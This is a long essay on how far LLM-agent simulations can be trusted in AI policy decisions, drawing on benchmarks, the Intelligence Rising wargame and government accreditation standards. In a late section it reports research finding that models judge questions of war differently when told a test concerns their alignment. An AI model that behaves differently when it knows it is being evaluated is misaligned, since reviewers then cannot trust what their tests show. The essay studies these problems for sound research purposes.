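Simple baselines can be hard to beat. Le and colleagues tested predictions on 99 bills about AI, of which 38 passed. They scored each method by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of passed bills and the share of failed bills that it predicted correctly. A rule based only on whether a bill was a US federal bill scored 0.86. A language model given the bill's text scored 0.80, or 0.89 when also given a dated list of earlier events. A version that combined several agents scored 0.96, but 64% of the bills had been decided before its models finished training,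 so the training data may have included those outcomes.

One of the baselines should be the same model without a simulation. In the test with 34 kinds of organisation, Le and colleagues compared a single prompt that asked about all 34 with separate agents that each played one. The single prompt did better with all three models. Letting the agents read one another's answers and revise their own hardly helped. If a single prompt forecasts as well as forty months of simulated negotiation, the negotiation has not improved the forecast, though it may still suggest explanations.

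### Policies that nobody adopted

Suppose a simulation passes this test on a hundred questions, and an official then asks what would have happened if the EU had kept the original start date of August 2026. One simulation estimates that 5% of small AI companies would have withdrawn products from the European market, and another estimates 30%. Both forecast the postponement correctly, but no later record can show which estimate is right because the duties did not start on that date.

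A model that is good at forecasting whether a law will pass may be poor at forecasting its effects, because the first mostly requires knowledge of legislatures and the second requires knowledge of companies. Even a model with a good record of forecasting what companies do may rely on correlations that a new policy would break. For example, if careful companies make safer products and also hire many compliance staff, a simulation might correctly predict safer products from companies with many such staff. But a law that forced every company to hire them might do nothing for safety.

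*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) shows how rarely researchers can check a claim about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. The paper tests whether language models can predict how events unfold in two settings, the board game Diplomacy and the prediction market Polymarket. In Diplomacy, researchers can change a player's order and have the game's software compute the result, but the software can't compute how the other human players would have reacted a year later in the game. In Polymarket, the best available reference for a changed action is the average price response in past records.

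A team can partly check a counterfactual claim. If one country's duties take effect in 2026 and a similar country's in 2027, the team can forecast the difference between the two countries. Before a decision, the team can also record a forecast for each option. It can score only the forecast for the chosen option, but nobody can adjust the others afterwards. These checks make a counterfactual claim more credible when the new policy resembles ones that governments have tried, but they help little with a first treaty between builders of very powerful AI.

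### What policy benchmarks measure

A benchmark might seem to offer a shortcut. Kang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *PolicySimEval*, present one for simulations used in policy assessment. It has 20 full scenarios with expert solutions, 65 narrower tasks, such as calibrating agents' behaviour, and 200 tasks generated by a program. They tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, with and without web search. These are the published "coverage rates" with web search, which were the best for both models:

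| Tasks | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 full scenarios | 24.5% | 16.3% |
| 65 narrower tasks | 15.0% | 12.9% |
| 200 generated tasks | 14.5% | 9.3% |

The paper's introduction calls the 24.5% "accuracy", but the coverage rate measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with an expert's. Answers with opposite meanings can overlap almost completely, as do "The regulator should delay the rule" and "The regulator should not delay the rule". A correct forecast worded differently from the expert's answer would score badly. Another of the benchmark's measures compares outcomes with "ideal" ones, which, like the expert's answers, are not observed outcomes.

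Some of the other results are hard to interpret. The paper defines one measure as the error in calibrating agents' behaviour, so lower should be better, but it presents GPT-4o's high value as a strength. Both models are also old. A policymaker can't learn from the scores how often a simulation is right or what the models of late 2026 can do.

The dataset of Le and colleagues comes closer because it scores bills against official records, but it is weaker on who gains and loses. For the 34 kinds of organisation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted the reference answers from published expert analyses, so a high score means agreement with a model's reading of those analyses. On a separate set of named organisations, two human annotators agreed 72% of the time.

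Their most useful result for simulation designers is that listing an action as an option swayed agents about as much as arguing for it. They took 121 proposals that one agent had made and another had accepted, and replayed each decision with different messages. The second agent took the proposed action 5.8% of the time without the proposal, 35.5% with the partner's full argument, and 40.5% when the prompt merely listed the action as an option. A transcript in which a company talks a regulator into a partnership may therefore show only that the regulator's agent had not already considered one. In another case, agents for NVIDIA and Microsoft proposed a partnership with each other, but according to the records the two companies contributed separately to the same federal programme.

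### Intelligence Rising

When there are no real events to check against, researchers can compare a simulation with a similar game played by people. The best-documented game about AI is Intelligence Rising, which researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and other universities have developed since 2018. Four teams usually take the roles of the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies. A game takes about four hours, and each turn represents two years.

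Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions, described in its own words, and divides its research effort among technologies on a fixed "tree". Teams commit without knowing the others' choices and may keep some of their own secret. A human facilitator then decides what happens, using dice and scores for each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power. The technology at the top of the tree is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

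*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Its evidence is the recollections of three facilitators, who had also helped create the game. They had filled in a report form for 17 of the games, and a colleague who did not run games used these forms to prepare reminders for them. Each facilitator then listed insights separately, and the three grouped them in a discussion that the colleague led.

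They describe twelve groups of recurring features, including these:

- Companies almost always race when research is public. They urge governments to take safety seriously but tend to neglect it themselves until the end.
- Governments and companies spy on one another, and the theft of AI secrets is among the most common events.
- Companies form blocs with their home governments. In quite a few games, the bloc that is behind attacks the leader to stop it from deploying.
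- Few games produce an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and at least one party usually breaks it.
- Governments react late, and global stability typically falls from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

No team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game. The games that ended well usually involved coordination between states, and often a pause before anyone reached the most advanced AI.

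Several of these results follow partly from the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early. Teams can win by gaining power, so it is unsurprising that they try to. After a treaty, the facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it wants to comply or defect, which presents defecting as an option to every team. The refusal to delay is more informative, because the rules allowed a delay and the facilitator suggested it. Still, a chief executive faces quite different pressures from a player in a four-hour game, who loses the fun of the ending by giving up the win.

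The researchers acknowledge other limits. The facilitators designed the game, ran it, interpreted it and wrote the paper, and they compared notes along the way, so their impressions are not independent. Players were mostly young, educated people from Europe and North America, many of whom already worked on AI or were training to do so. Small start-ups appear in the game only as outside shocks. The paper also gives few counts. "Often" might mean 15 games or 35, so the results are hard to compare with those of a simulation that reports percentages.

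The game is also mainly a teaching tool. Its page at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Intelligence Rising*, lists the game's first function as making this kind of AI and its risks feel more plausible. That is a reasonable aim for a workshop, but a designer with that aim will naturally prefer rules that lead to dramatic endings.

### When a human game and a simulation agree

Suppose a team builds a version of Intelligence Rising with LLM agents, and the agents race, spy and break treaties just as people did. There are at least three possible explanations besides two independent methods reaching the same result. The rules may push any player towards a race. The agents and the human players may have been influenced by the same commentary about AI races. Or the model's training data may have included the results, since a preprint of the paper appeared in 2024 with a summary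 of all twelve groups of features.

Researchers can test each explanation. For the rules, they can again use random players as a baseline. If random players' treaties collapse almost as often as the agents' do, the agents' reasoning explains very little. For memory, they can describe the game to the model without letting it play, and ask what usually happens. A model that lists the published results may be repeating them when it plays, although it could also have guessed them without having read them. The most convincing test is to change a rule that matters, such as rewarding teams for a safe world instead of for power, have new groups of people play this version, and keep their results private until the agents have played it too. If the agents change their behaviour as people do, neither the published results nor the unchanged rules can explain the similarity.

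The shared commentary is harder to exclude because human players can't forget what they have read either. Players from outside the field and former officials would help.

A successful test shows only that LLM agents can stand in for similar human players in a similar game, not that governments behave like either group. Such stand-ins would still be useful, since 43 games with human players took nearly 200 hours of facilitation. Disagreement between the agents and people can be more informative than agreement. For example, if companies played by LLM agents often delayed deployment for safety, which no human team did, the researcher would have good reason to distrust the simulation's optimistic endings.

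### What wargames can establish

Wargamers have argued for decades about how much even human games prove. In *The Art of Wargaming* (1990), Peter Perla treats a wargame as a way to explore how people make decisions and warns against using it to calculate results. In *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006), Robert Rubel asks when a game yields valid knowledge. He argues that a game can reveal how the parts of a situation fit together, but someone must judge whether an insight comes from the situation or from the way the game was built. On either view, if 43 games all end in a race, it doesn't follow that a real race is certain.

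Erik Lin-Greenberg, Reid Pauly and Jacquelyn Schneider are more optimistic in *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (2022). They argue that wargames can provide data on decisions that are too rare or too secret to observe, if researchers design them for that purpose and pay attention to who plays. A researcher can run the same crisis with many groups and change one condition, as in an experiment. The results can support claims about how that condition affects those players, but researchers still need to argue that real leaders would respond similarly. Intelligence Rising wasn't designed this way, so it is better suited to the more modest uses that Perla and Rubel describe.

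Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever play like experts in matrix wargames, in which players argue for their actions. Professionals run games more to study how people reach decisions than to see how the game ends, so replacing the people with models removes what is being studied. Human players have grudges, preferences and a concern for survival, and they forget things. A language model pursues the goal it is given and draws on far more information than any official could. Cohen also doubts that models can keep a secret or stay within the rules, and cites the break-in at Hugging Face.

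The point about process is strong, and the harmonious discussions that Lamparth and colleagues found in their simulated teams support it. Other parts are weaker. Cohen offers examples but does not compare human and artificial players. A designer can imitate some forgetting by shortening an agent's memory. A player's grudge against the facilitator makes a game more human, but no more like a cabinet meeting. Saying "ever" is also a bold claim about a technology that changes this fast.

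Supporters mostly defend a narrower claim than the one Cohen attacks. Cohen acknowledges that the more moderate supporters want to cut costs and to repeat games that would otherwise take many people and a lot of time. Chupilkin, writing five months earlier, uses such games only to probe theories, and values them because researchers can run them openly and at scale and read the agents' private reasoning. The objection that the players aren't human does little to weaken the case for that use.

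The two sides are compatible if the cheaper LLM games come first. A team could run a thousand of them to find the rule or event that seems to decide the outcome, then spend its budget on a few dozen human games that vary only that rule or event. If people respond differently from the model, the team has learned something about the model. If they respond in the same way, it has a result about people that doesn't depend on the model.

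## Standards for accepting a simulation in a policy decision

Even after a simulation passes its tests, someone has to decide whether it is good enough to use. Governments have formal procedures for this decision, which they wrote for conventional computer models. The main ones are in the US Department of Defense's instruction on modelling and simulation (DoD, 2024), NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), and the UK Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025).

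| | Who signs off | What the approval covers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense | An accreditation authority | One specific intended use | Test results, limits and risks of an identified version, judged against set criteria |
| NASA | Programme managers, with a Technical Authority | A recorded intended use, mainly in critical decisions | Results judged against criteria for verification, validation, uncertainty and sensitivity |
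| UK government | An approver, after a separate assurer has checked the work | The question in an agreed specification | Logs of data, assumptions and decisions, and a statement of the checks done |

### How the official procedures work

In the US military, accreditation is the official certification that a simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose. The Department of Defense defines that purpose narrowly, as a class of problems, a way of using the simulation and a kind of output. Accreditation for comparing two ship designs, for example, would not cover forecasting losses in a battle.

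Judging whether a simulation is realistic is a separate job from approving its use. The Defense Intelligence Agency makes the final decision on whether a simulation represents foreign forces accurately, and the US armed services do so for their own forces. So a navy office that wants to buy missiles can't decide by itself that the simulated enemy is realistic.

Weapons tests have stricter rules. In undated guidance, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, told test agencies to assess models themselves and not rely on anyone else's assessment. The office also had to agree to the accreditation plan before an agency carried it out, which made it harder to choose the criteria after seeing the results. A newer manual, DoD's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), now covers such tests.

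NASA's standard draws on findings from the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. How strict its requirements are depends on criticality, which combines the simulation's influence on a decision with the consequences of that decision. Managers must keep a list of known defects and give a reason whenever they don't meet a requirement.

Under the UK guidance, a commissioner asks the question, an analyst does the work, an assurer checks it and an approver signs it off. In a small project one person may hold several roles, but nobody may be both analyst and assurer. The Government Analysis Function wants more checking when a method is new, when the results will affect the public, or when a decision depends heavily on one piece of analysis. An LLM simulation of AI regulation could easily meet all three conditions.

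### Where a commercial language model doesn't fit

The procedures assume that an agency knows which model it approved and can keep a copy. An agency that rents a commercial language model can be sure of neither, because the provider can change or withdraw the model. NASA requires developers to keep the data sets and software they used to build a simulation. A team that rents a model can keep its own prompts, code and logs, but not the provider's model or training data. With those records, an auditor could check what the agents did but not run the simulation again.

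A downloadable model solves much of this problem. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates how companies adopt AI with and without insurance. It uses one exact copy of Qwen3-8B, identified by a 40-character code. The log contains the full prompt, raw replies and resulting action for each of 179,926 high-level decisions. This record is excellent, but it covers only six runs. Qwen3-8B is also small, and the researchers switched off its step-by-step reasoning. A team that wants a permanent copy may have to accept a less capable agent.

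It is also unclear who could judge whether a simulated AI company is realistic. If AI governance copied the military rule, each company would have the final say on its own portrayal, and a company facing regulation would have a reason to prefer a flattering one. No body comparable to the Defense Intelligence Agency collects inside knowledge of AI companies to validate simulations of them.

A simulation of a law that nobody has adopted can't meet some requirements, such as the one for NASA's top validation score. NASA's scores run from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4, according to *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a glossary by the company Validas. For validation, a 4 means that all the simulation's outputs compare well with data from the real system throughout its operation.

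Official guidance has begun to address AI models. The Government Analysis Function classes most of them as black boxes, for which it puts more weight on the design of the analysis and expert validation of the outputs. It also suggests automatic checks for unexpected behaviour and regular reports to the commissioner on the model's "health". NASA (2026) has added guidance on AI models to the handbook that accompanies its standard. These additions help with models that drift, but they don't provide the missing evidence about how AI companies behave.

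### Proposals for simulations with LLM agents

Matlin and Riedl (2026) want these simulations to come with an auditable safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. For a simulation, the main claim might be that it can show which of two testing laws companies are less likely to evade. The developers would divide this into smaller claims, such as that the agents understand the law and that the adjudicator treats evasion consistently, and link each claim to logs that a reviewer can inspect. Ye and colleagues' Audit Card and Epstein's adjudication statement would provide some of this material.

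The advantage over a checklist is that a reviewer can see which claims depend on which others. If the agents turn out to misread the law, every later claim about their strategy also fails, even if the team completed all the other checks.

Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, are more concerned with power. They point out that the same simulation of a crowd could help planners to evacuate it or an attacker to harm it. They set three preconditions:

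- Do not treat simulations of marginalised populations as neutral technical outputs. If an agency wrongly turned away many immigrants who applied for support, its records would show few recipients, and a model that fitted those records might "predict" little need. Developers should therefore also compare the model with what the community reports, involve the community in producing the calibration data, and state which differences within the group the model can't capture.
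- Do not simulate populations without their participation. The people concerned should help choose the scenarios, the assumptions about behaviour and the outcomes before anyone builds the model. They should later be able to read the results in plain language and contest the interpretation.
- Do not simulate without accountability. The official record should name who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who validated it. The commissioning party should not control the validation, and people whom the decision affects need a formal way to challenge it.

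Another proposal is for developers to publish "development and deployment reports" that cover how they built and validated the simulation, who should interpret it, and where its use succeeded or failed. Developers would update the report with each new use, so an official could see whether the simulation had already misled another agency.

The position paper *Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), treats validation as a problem for the whole research field. It describes current evaluation methods as sparse, inconsistent and rarely shared between disciplines, and warns of premature use in high-stakes settings. It proposes that researchers stop expanding and agree on shared benchmarks, open data and reproducible protocols.

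Under all of these proposals, convincing transcripts would not be sufficient evidence, and outsiders should be able to check the work. The proposals conflict on at least three points.

One question is whether tests should be common to all simulations or specific to a use. Shared benchmarks stop developers from picking the tests that suit them, but a good score on a benchmark about elections is little evidence that a simulation models AI companies well. A safety case can address the exact policy question, but the simulation's developers choose the argument. Screening out weak simulations with a shared benchmark and then requiring a safety case for the particular use would limit both problems.

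How much of a simulation to publish is harder to decide. Open data let others find mistakes, but an accurate simulation of how companies evade testing would also show companies how to evade it. Under the UK rules, departments should publish a list of their business-critical models, but may leave out any model if knowing about it might change people's behaviour. For AI policy, a reasonable compromise seems to be to give an independent reviewer everything and publish a redacted version.

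Participation can also undermine independence. Luo and colleagues are thinking mainly of people with little power, but the simulated population in AI governance is often a few very rich companies. It makes sense to ask their staff for facts that outsiders don't know, such as how long an internal safety check takes, but letting them choose the outcomes would be a mistake. The participation requirement applies better to the workers and users the policy is supposed to protect, and most simulations of AI companies leave them out.

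### A worked case

This simulation and its results are invented. LLM agents play three AI companies for 24 months. Before each release, a company can do five safety checks or skip some of them to launch sooner. A new law requires one of the five, a test by an outside laboratory, and the program blocks any release without it. The team runs the simulation 100 times with the law and 100 times without it. The companies skip 40% of all checks without the law and 24% with it, so a press release announces that mandatory testing reduces corner-cutting by 40%.

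Half of the reduction in skipped checks, from 40% to 24%, is automatic. Without the law, the companies skip each of the five checks 40% of the time. With it, they can't skip the mandatory one, so the average would fall to 32% even if they treated the other four as before. They actually skip those four 30% of the time, which brings the average down to 24%. The informative result is therefore the fall from 40% to 30% on the four voluntary checks. If the rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the margin of error on this difference is about 4 points.

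**Exploratory use.** The team first checks, under the same settings as in the simulation, that the agents understand the law and the release rules. It then repeats the comparison with a second family of models and several wordings of the prompt. The result fails if, in any of these versions, the companies no longer skip fewer voluntary checks when one check is mandatory. If it passes, an official may rely on this statement: "In a simulation, AI companies played by language models skipped fewer voluntary safety checks when one check was mandatory. It is worth finding out whether this happens in other industries."

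**Mechanism use.** The team thinks the law works because a company that fails the outside test has to wait two months before it can release, so companies do their own checks to avoid failing. The team records in advance that the law's effect should fall below 5 points if failing doesn't delay the release. It also tries a law unrelated to safety, in case the agents become more careful whenever a prompt mentions a new law. With 400 runs of each version, the margin of error on a difference is about 2 points.

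| Version | Voluntary checks skipped |
|---|---|
| No law | 40% |
| Mandatory test, two-month delay after a failure | 30% |
| Mandatory test, no delay after a failure | 38% |
| Mandatory test, equally long delays given out at random | 39% |
| Law on registering the company's address | 39% |

These results support the explanation. It would have failed if the simulated companies had still skipped only 31% of the checks without the delay, or if the address law had worked as well as the testing law. The permitted wording is "In this simulation, and with the models tested, mandatory testing reduces skipped checks mainly because failing the test delays a release." Shortening this to "Companies respond to delays" would be wrong because no real company took part.

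A government is now deciding whether to pass the law. Before any further runs, it agrees with the team on the smallest effect that would make the law worthwhile, say 5 points. The team then gives the simulated companies ways to avoid the test, such as splitting a release into many small updates, launching abroad or using the model only internally. It also replaces the adjudicator, looks for industries that introduced a similar test, and records forecasts before a similar law takes effect elsewhere. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that matching past data doesn't justify trust in a simulated intervention, so the evidence from other industries should cover the period after their rules changed.

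The team also needs games with people who have worked in such companies. If human games vary as much as the simulated runs, 12 games with the law and 12 without give a margin of 12 points, which is larger than the effect. Reducing the margin to 6 points takes 96 games with 288 company teams. Few governments could find that many suitable players. A smaller set of games could still show whether people find ways around the law that the agents missed.

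The policy claim fails if the effect drops below 5 points once companies can avoid the test, if comparable industries did fewer voluntary checks after a test became mandatory, or if human teams regularly treat the outside test as a replacement for their own checks. If none of these happens, the official may say: "Simulations, games with former company staff and evidence from other industries suggest that mandatory testing would make companies skip fewer voluntary checks, provided that failing the test delays a release. We can't say how large the effect would be." If the team has done only the simulation, the official has to go back to the mechanism wording, even if the vote is next week.

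### Experts and wargames rarely pass such tests

One objection to this standard is that governments don't apply it to other advisers. A minister may pass a law after hearing from three experts whose past forecasts nobody has scored. Lamparth and colleagues note that wargames have long shaped military strategy and nations' responses to threats. According to *Effective and responsible use of large language models in strategic wargaming* (2026), the military often depends on scarce expertise to ensure that its wargames are good. Rejecting a simulation for lack of validation may therefore leave policymakers relying on evidence that has been tested even less.

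A fair comparison between experts and a simulation would score both on the same forecasts, recorded in advance. It should also compare experts alone with experts who have the simulation, since that is usually the real choice. A government could give the simulation to a random half of 40 officials and ask all 40 to forecast 30 events that will be settled within a year. If the officials with the simulation forecast worse, the simulation is doing harm, even if it did well in its own tests.

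Not every simulation should be judged by its forecasts. *When the world's at stake* (War on the Rocks, 2026), like Cohen, treats wargames as a way to study how people think. If a ministry runs a game so that its staff discover they don't know whom to call, the game can succeed without predicting anything. A simulation with LLM agents could be cheaper than such a game and still not be a substitute for it.

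There are also reasons to hold simulations to a somewhat higher standard than experts. An official can question an expert, who has a reputation to lose, whereas an LLM agent's explanation of its decision may have little to do with what produced it. If ten departments use the same language model, one flaw can affect all ten. Simulations also produce exact percentages, which are easy to quote without the conditions attached to them. Experts may still be unreliable, and those who have read the same reports can share mistakes too. The best response to the double standard is to keep testing simulations and start scoring experts as well.

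### The cost of waiting

A government that waits for validation may leave a real danger unregulated in the meantime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the testing law has a 70% chance of producing a benefit of 10 points a month and a 30% chance of causing a harm of 15 points a month. The law would last five years, and a perfect validation study would take six months.

- Passing the law now and never reviewing it is worth 2.5 points a month on average, or 150 in total.
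- Waiting for the study, and passing the law only if it helps, is worth 7 points a month for the remaining 54 months, or 378.
- Passing it now and repealing it after six months if the study shows harm is worth 15 plus 378, or 393.

In this example, acting with a review is slightly better than waiting, and both are much better than acting without a review. If the study took four years, waiting would be worth only 84 points, and it would be better to act at once. The calculation also overstates the value of waiting, because no real study would be perfect. For acting with a review, it assumes that a legislature will repeal a law on time.

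The need for speed is a good argument for a temporary law with a review date, but it doesn't make the simulation's evidence any stronger. The Government Analysis Function accepts that urgency can outweigh the risk of poor quality, but wants analysts to say openly when they had too little time for checks.

### When approval misleads

A formal standard can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose 100 simulations are submitted for approval and only 20 are good enough. If the standard passes 90% of the good ones and, because its tests are easy, 30% of the bad ones, it approves 18 good simulations and 24 bad ones. An approved simulation is more likely to be good than one chosen at random from the 100, but most of the approved ones are bad. If the standard passed only 5% of the bad ones, 18 of the 22 approved simulations would be good. A standard's value depends mostly on how often it rejects bad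 simulations, and nobody has measured this for simulations with LLM agents.

Documentation is a poor guide to how thoroughly a simulation has been tested. NASA explains that requiring a team to record an activity doesn't mean requiring the team to do it, and its standard doesn't make technical reviews compulsory. This is sensible for an agency that runs many kinds of model, but a team can fill in every heading of a development report and write "none" under external validation, and a reader could mistake the complete report for a complete set of tests.

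Good procedures can also miss ordinary mistakes. The UK guidance describes how quality assurance at England's Department for Education missed an error in school funding allocations for 2024–25. The department ran an internal review and published an independent one. Someone can check a school funding calculation against a formula, but there is no such formula for how an AI company will react to a new law.

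People may keep using an approved result after its caveats have been forgotten. Luo and colleagues warn that once a provisional result enters the policy record, later modellers may treat it as an established baseline and calibrate their own models to it. In the worked case, another ministry might build the 10-point effect into its budget forecast, and a third might then cite that forecast as confirmation of the effect. It would help to give the result an expiry date and to require anyone who quotes the number to include the approved wording.

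For each approval, the reviewer should also name a test that the simulation could realistically have failed. The reviewer should publish rejections as well as approvals. Officials learn very little from an approval if the reviewer has never rejected anything.

### After the model changes

Approval covers only the version that reviewers tested, so when the provider replaces the language model, the team has to repeat at least the comprehension check, the main comparison and a sample of the adjudicator's rulings.

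The team should decide beforehand how large a change it can tolerate, and approve the new version only if the results rule out anything larger. A common mistake would be to accept the new version because a test found no statistically significant difference from the old one. In the worked case, suppose the law's true effect falls from 10 points to 5 with the new model. With 100 runs per condition for each version, the margin on the change is about 6 points, so the team would often miss the drop. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes about 385 runs per condition for each version.

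The team could avoid most of this by saving a downloadable model and never updating it. That works for a simulation of people or companies, if the saved model has been validated against them, but not for one meant to show how AI advisers behave, because officials will soon be using newer advisers.

Even an unchanged model may behave differently in a test than in use. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that models' judgements about war change when they are told the test concerns their alignment (whether an AI system acts as its developers intend). A reviewer who announces an acceptance test in the prompt may therefore approve a simulation that behaves differently when officials use it. The reviewer should test with the prompts officials will use, and repeat some of the tests after the simulation is in service.

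A simulation may also go out of date without any change to the software, for example if one of the three companies buys another or a court strikes down part of the testing law. The Government Analysis Function suggests a "sunset date", after which nobody should use a model or its results. Six months would be more sensible for a simulation of the AI industry than the several years that might suit a model of road traffic.

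### Who reviews and who is responsible

The official procedures all separate some of the roles, but they would allow a reviewer from the same institution, and in the UK the assurer can be a colleague from a neighbouring team. Under the stricter rule of Luo and colleagues, the commissioning party should not control the validation. This rule seems right for a law that affects powerful companies, whether the sponsor is one of those companies or a ministry that has already announced the law. The reviewer needs access to the full logs, funding that doesn't depend on the verdict, and permission to publish the verdict. For a small exploratory study, a colleague who didn't work on the project is enough.

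However, responsibility for the decision can't pass to the reviewer. Luo and colleagues describe how the developer, the commissioning party and the policymaker can each blame the others when a simulation contributes to harm, which leaves the people affected with nobody to hold to account. UK departments remain accountable for the quality of analysis they buy from outside, and one named individual is accountable for each role even if a committee fills it. In the worked case, the developer would answer for the code and logs, the reviewer for the validation, and the minister for passing the law.

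A simulation cannot settle every part of a policy decision. An emergency planner told Li and colleagues that the changes they had made together were "process changes, not policy", because the policy was still to protect life. In AI governance, people often disagree about the goal itself. A simulation might show that mandatory testing leads to fewer skipped checks and slower releases, but whether the extra safety is worth the delay is a political choice, which a minister hides by saying that "the model recommends testing".

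The minister should state in writing whether the decision would have been the same without the simulation. If so, modest checking is enough, and the minister can defend the law on other grounds. If the simulation changed the decision, the public record should include the approved wording, the failed tests and the name of the person who accepted the remaining risk.
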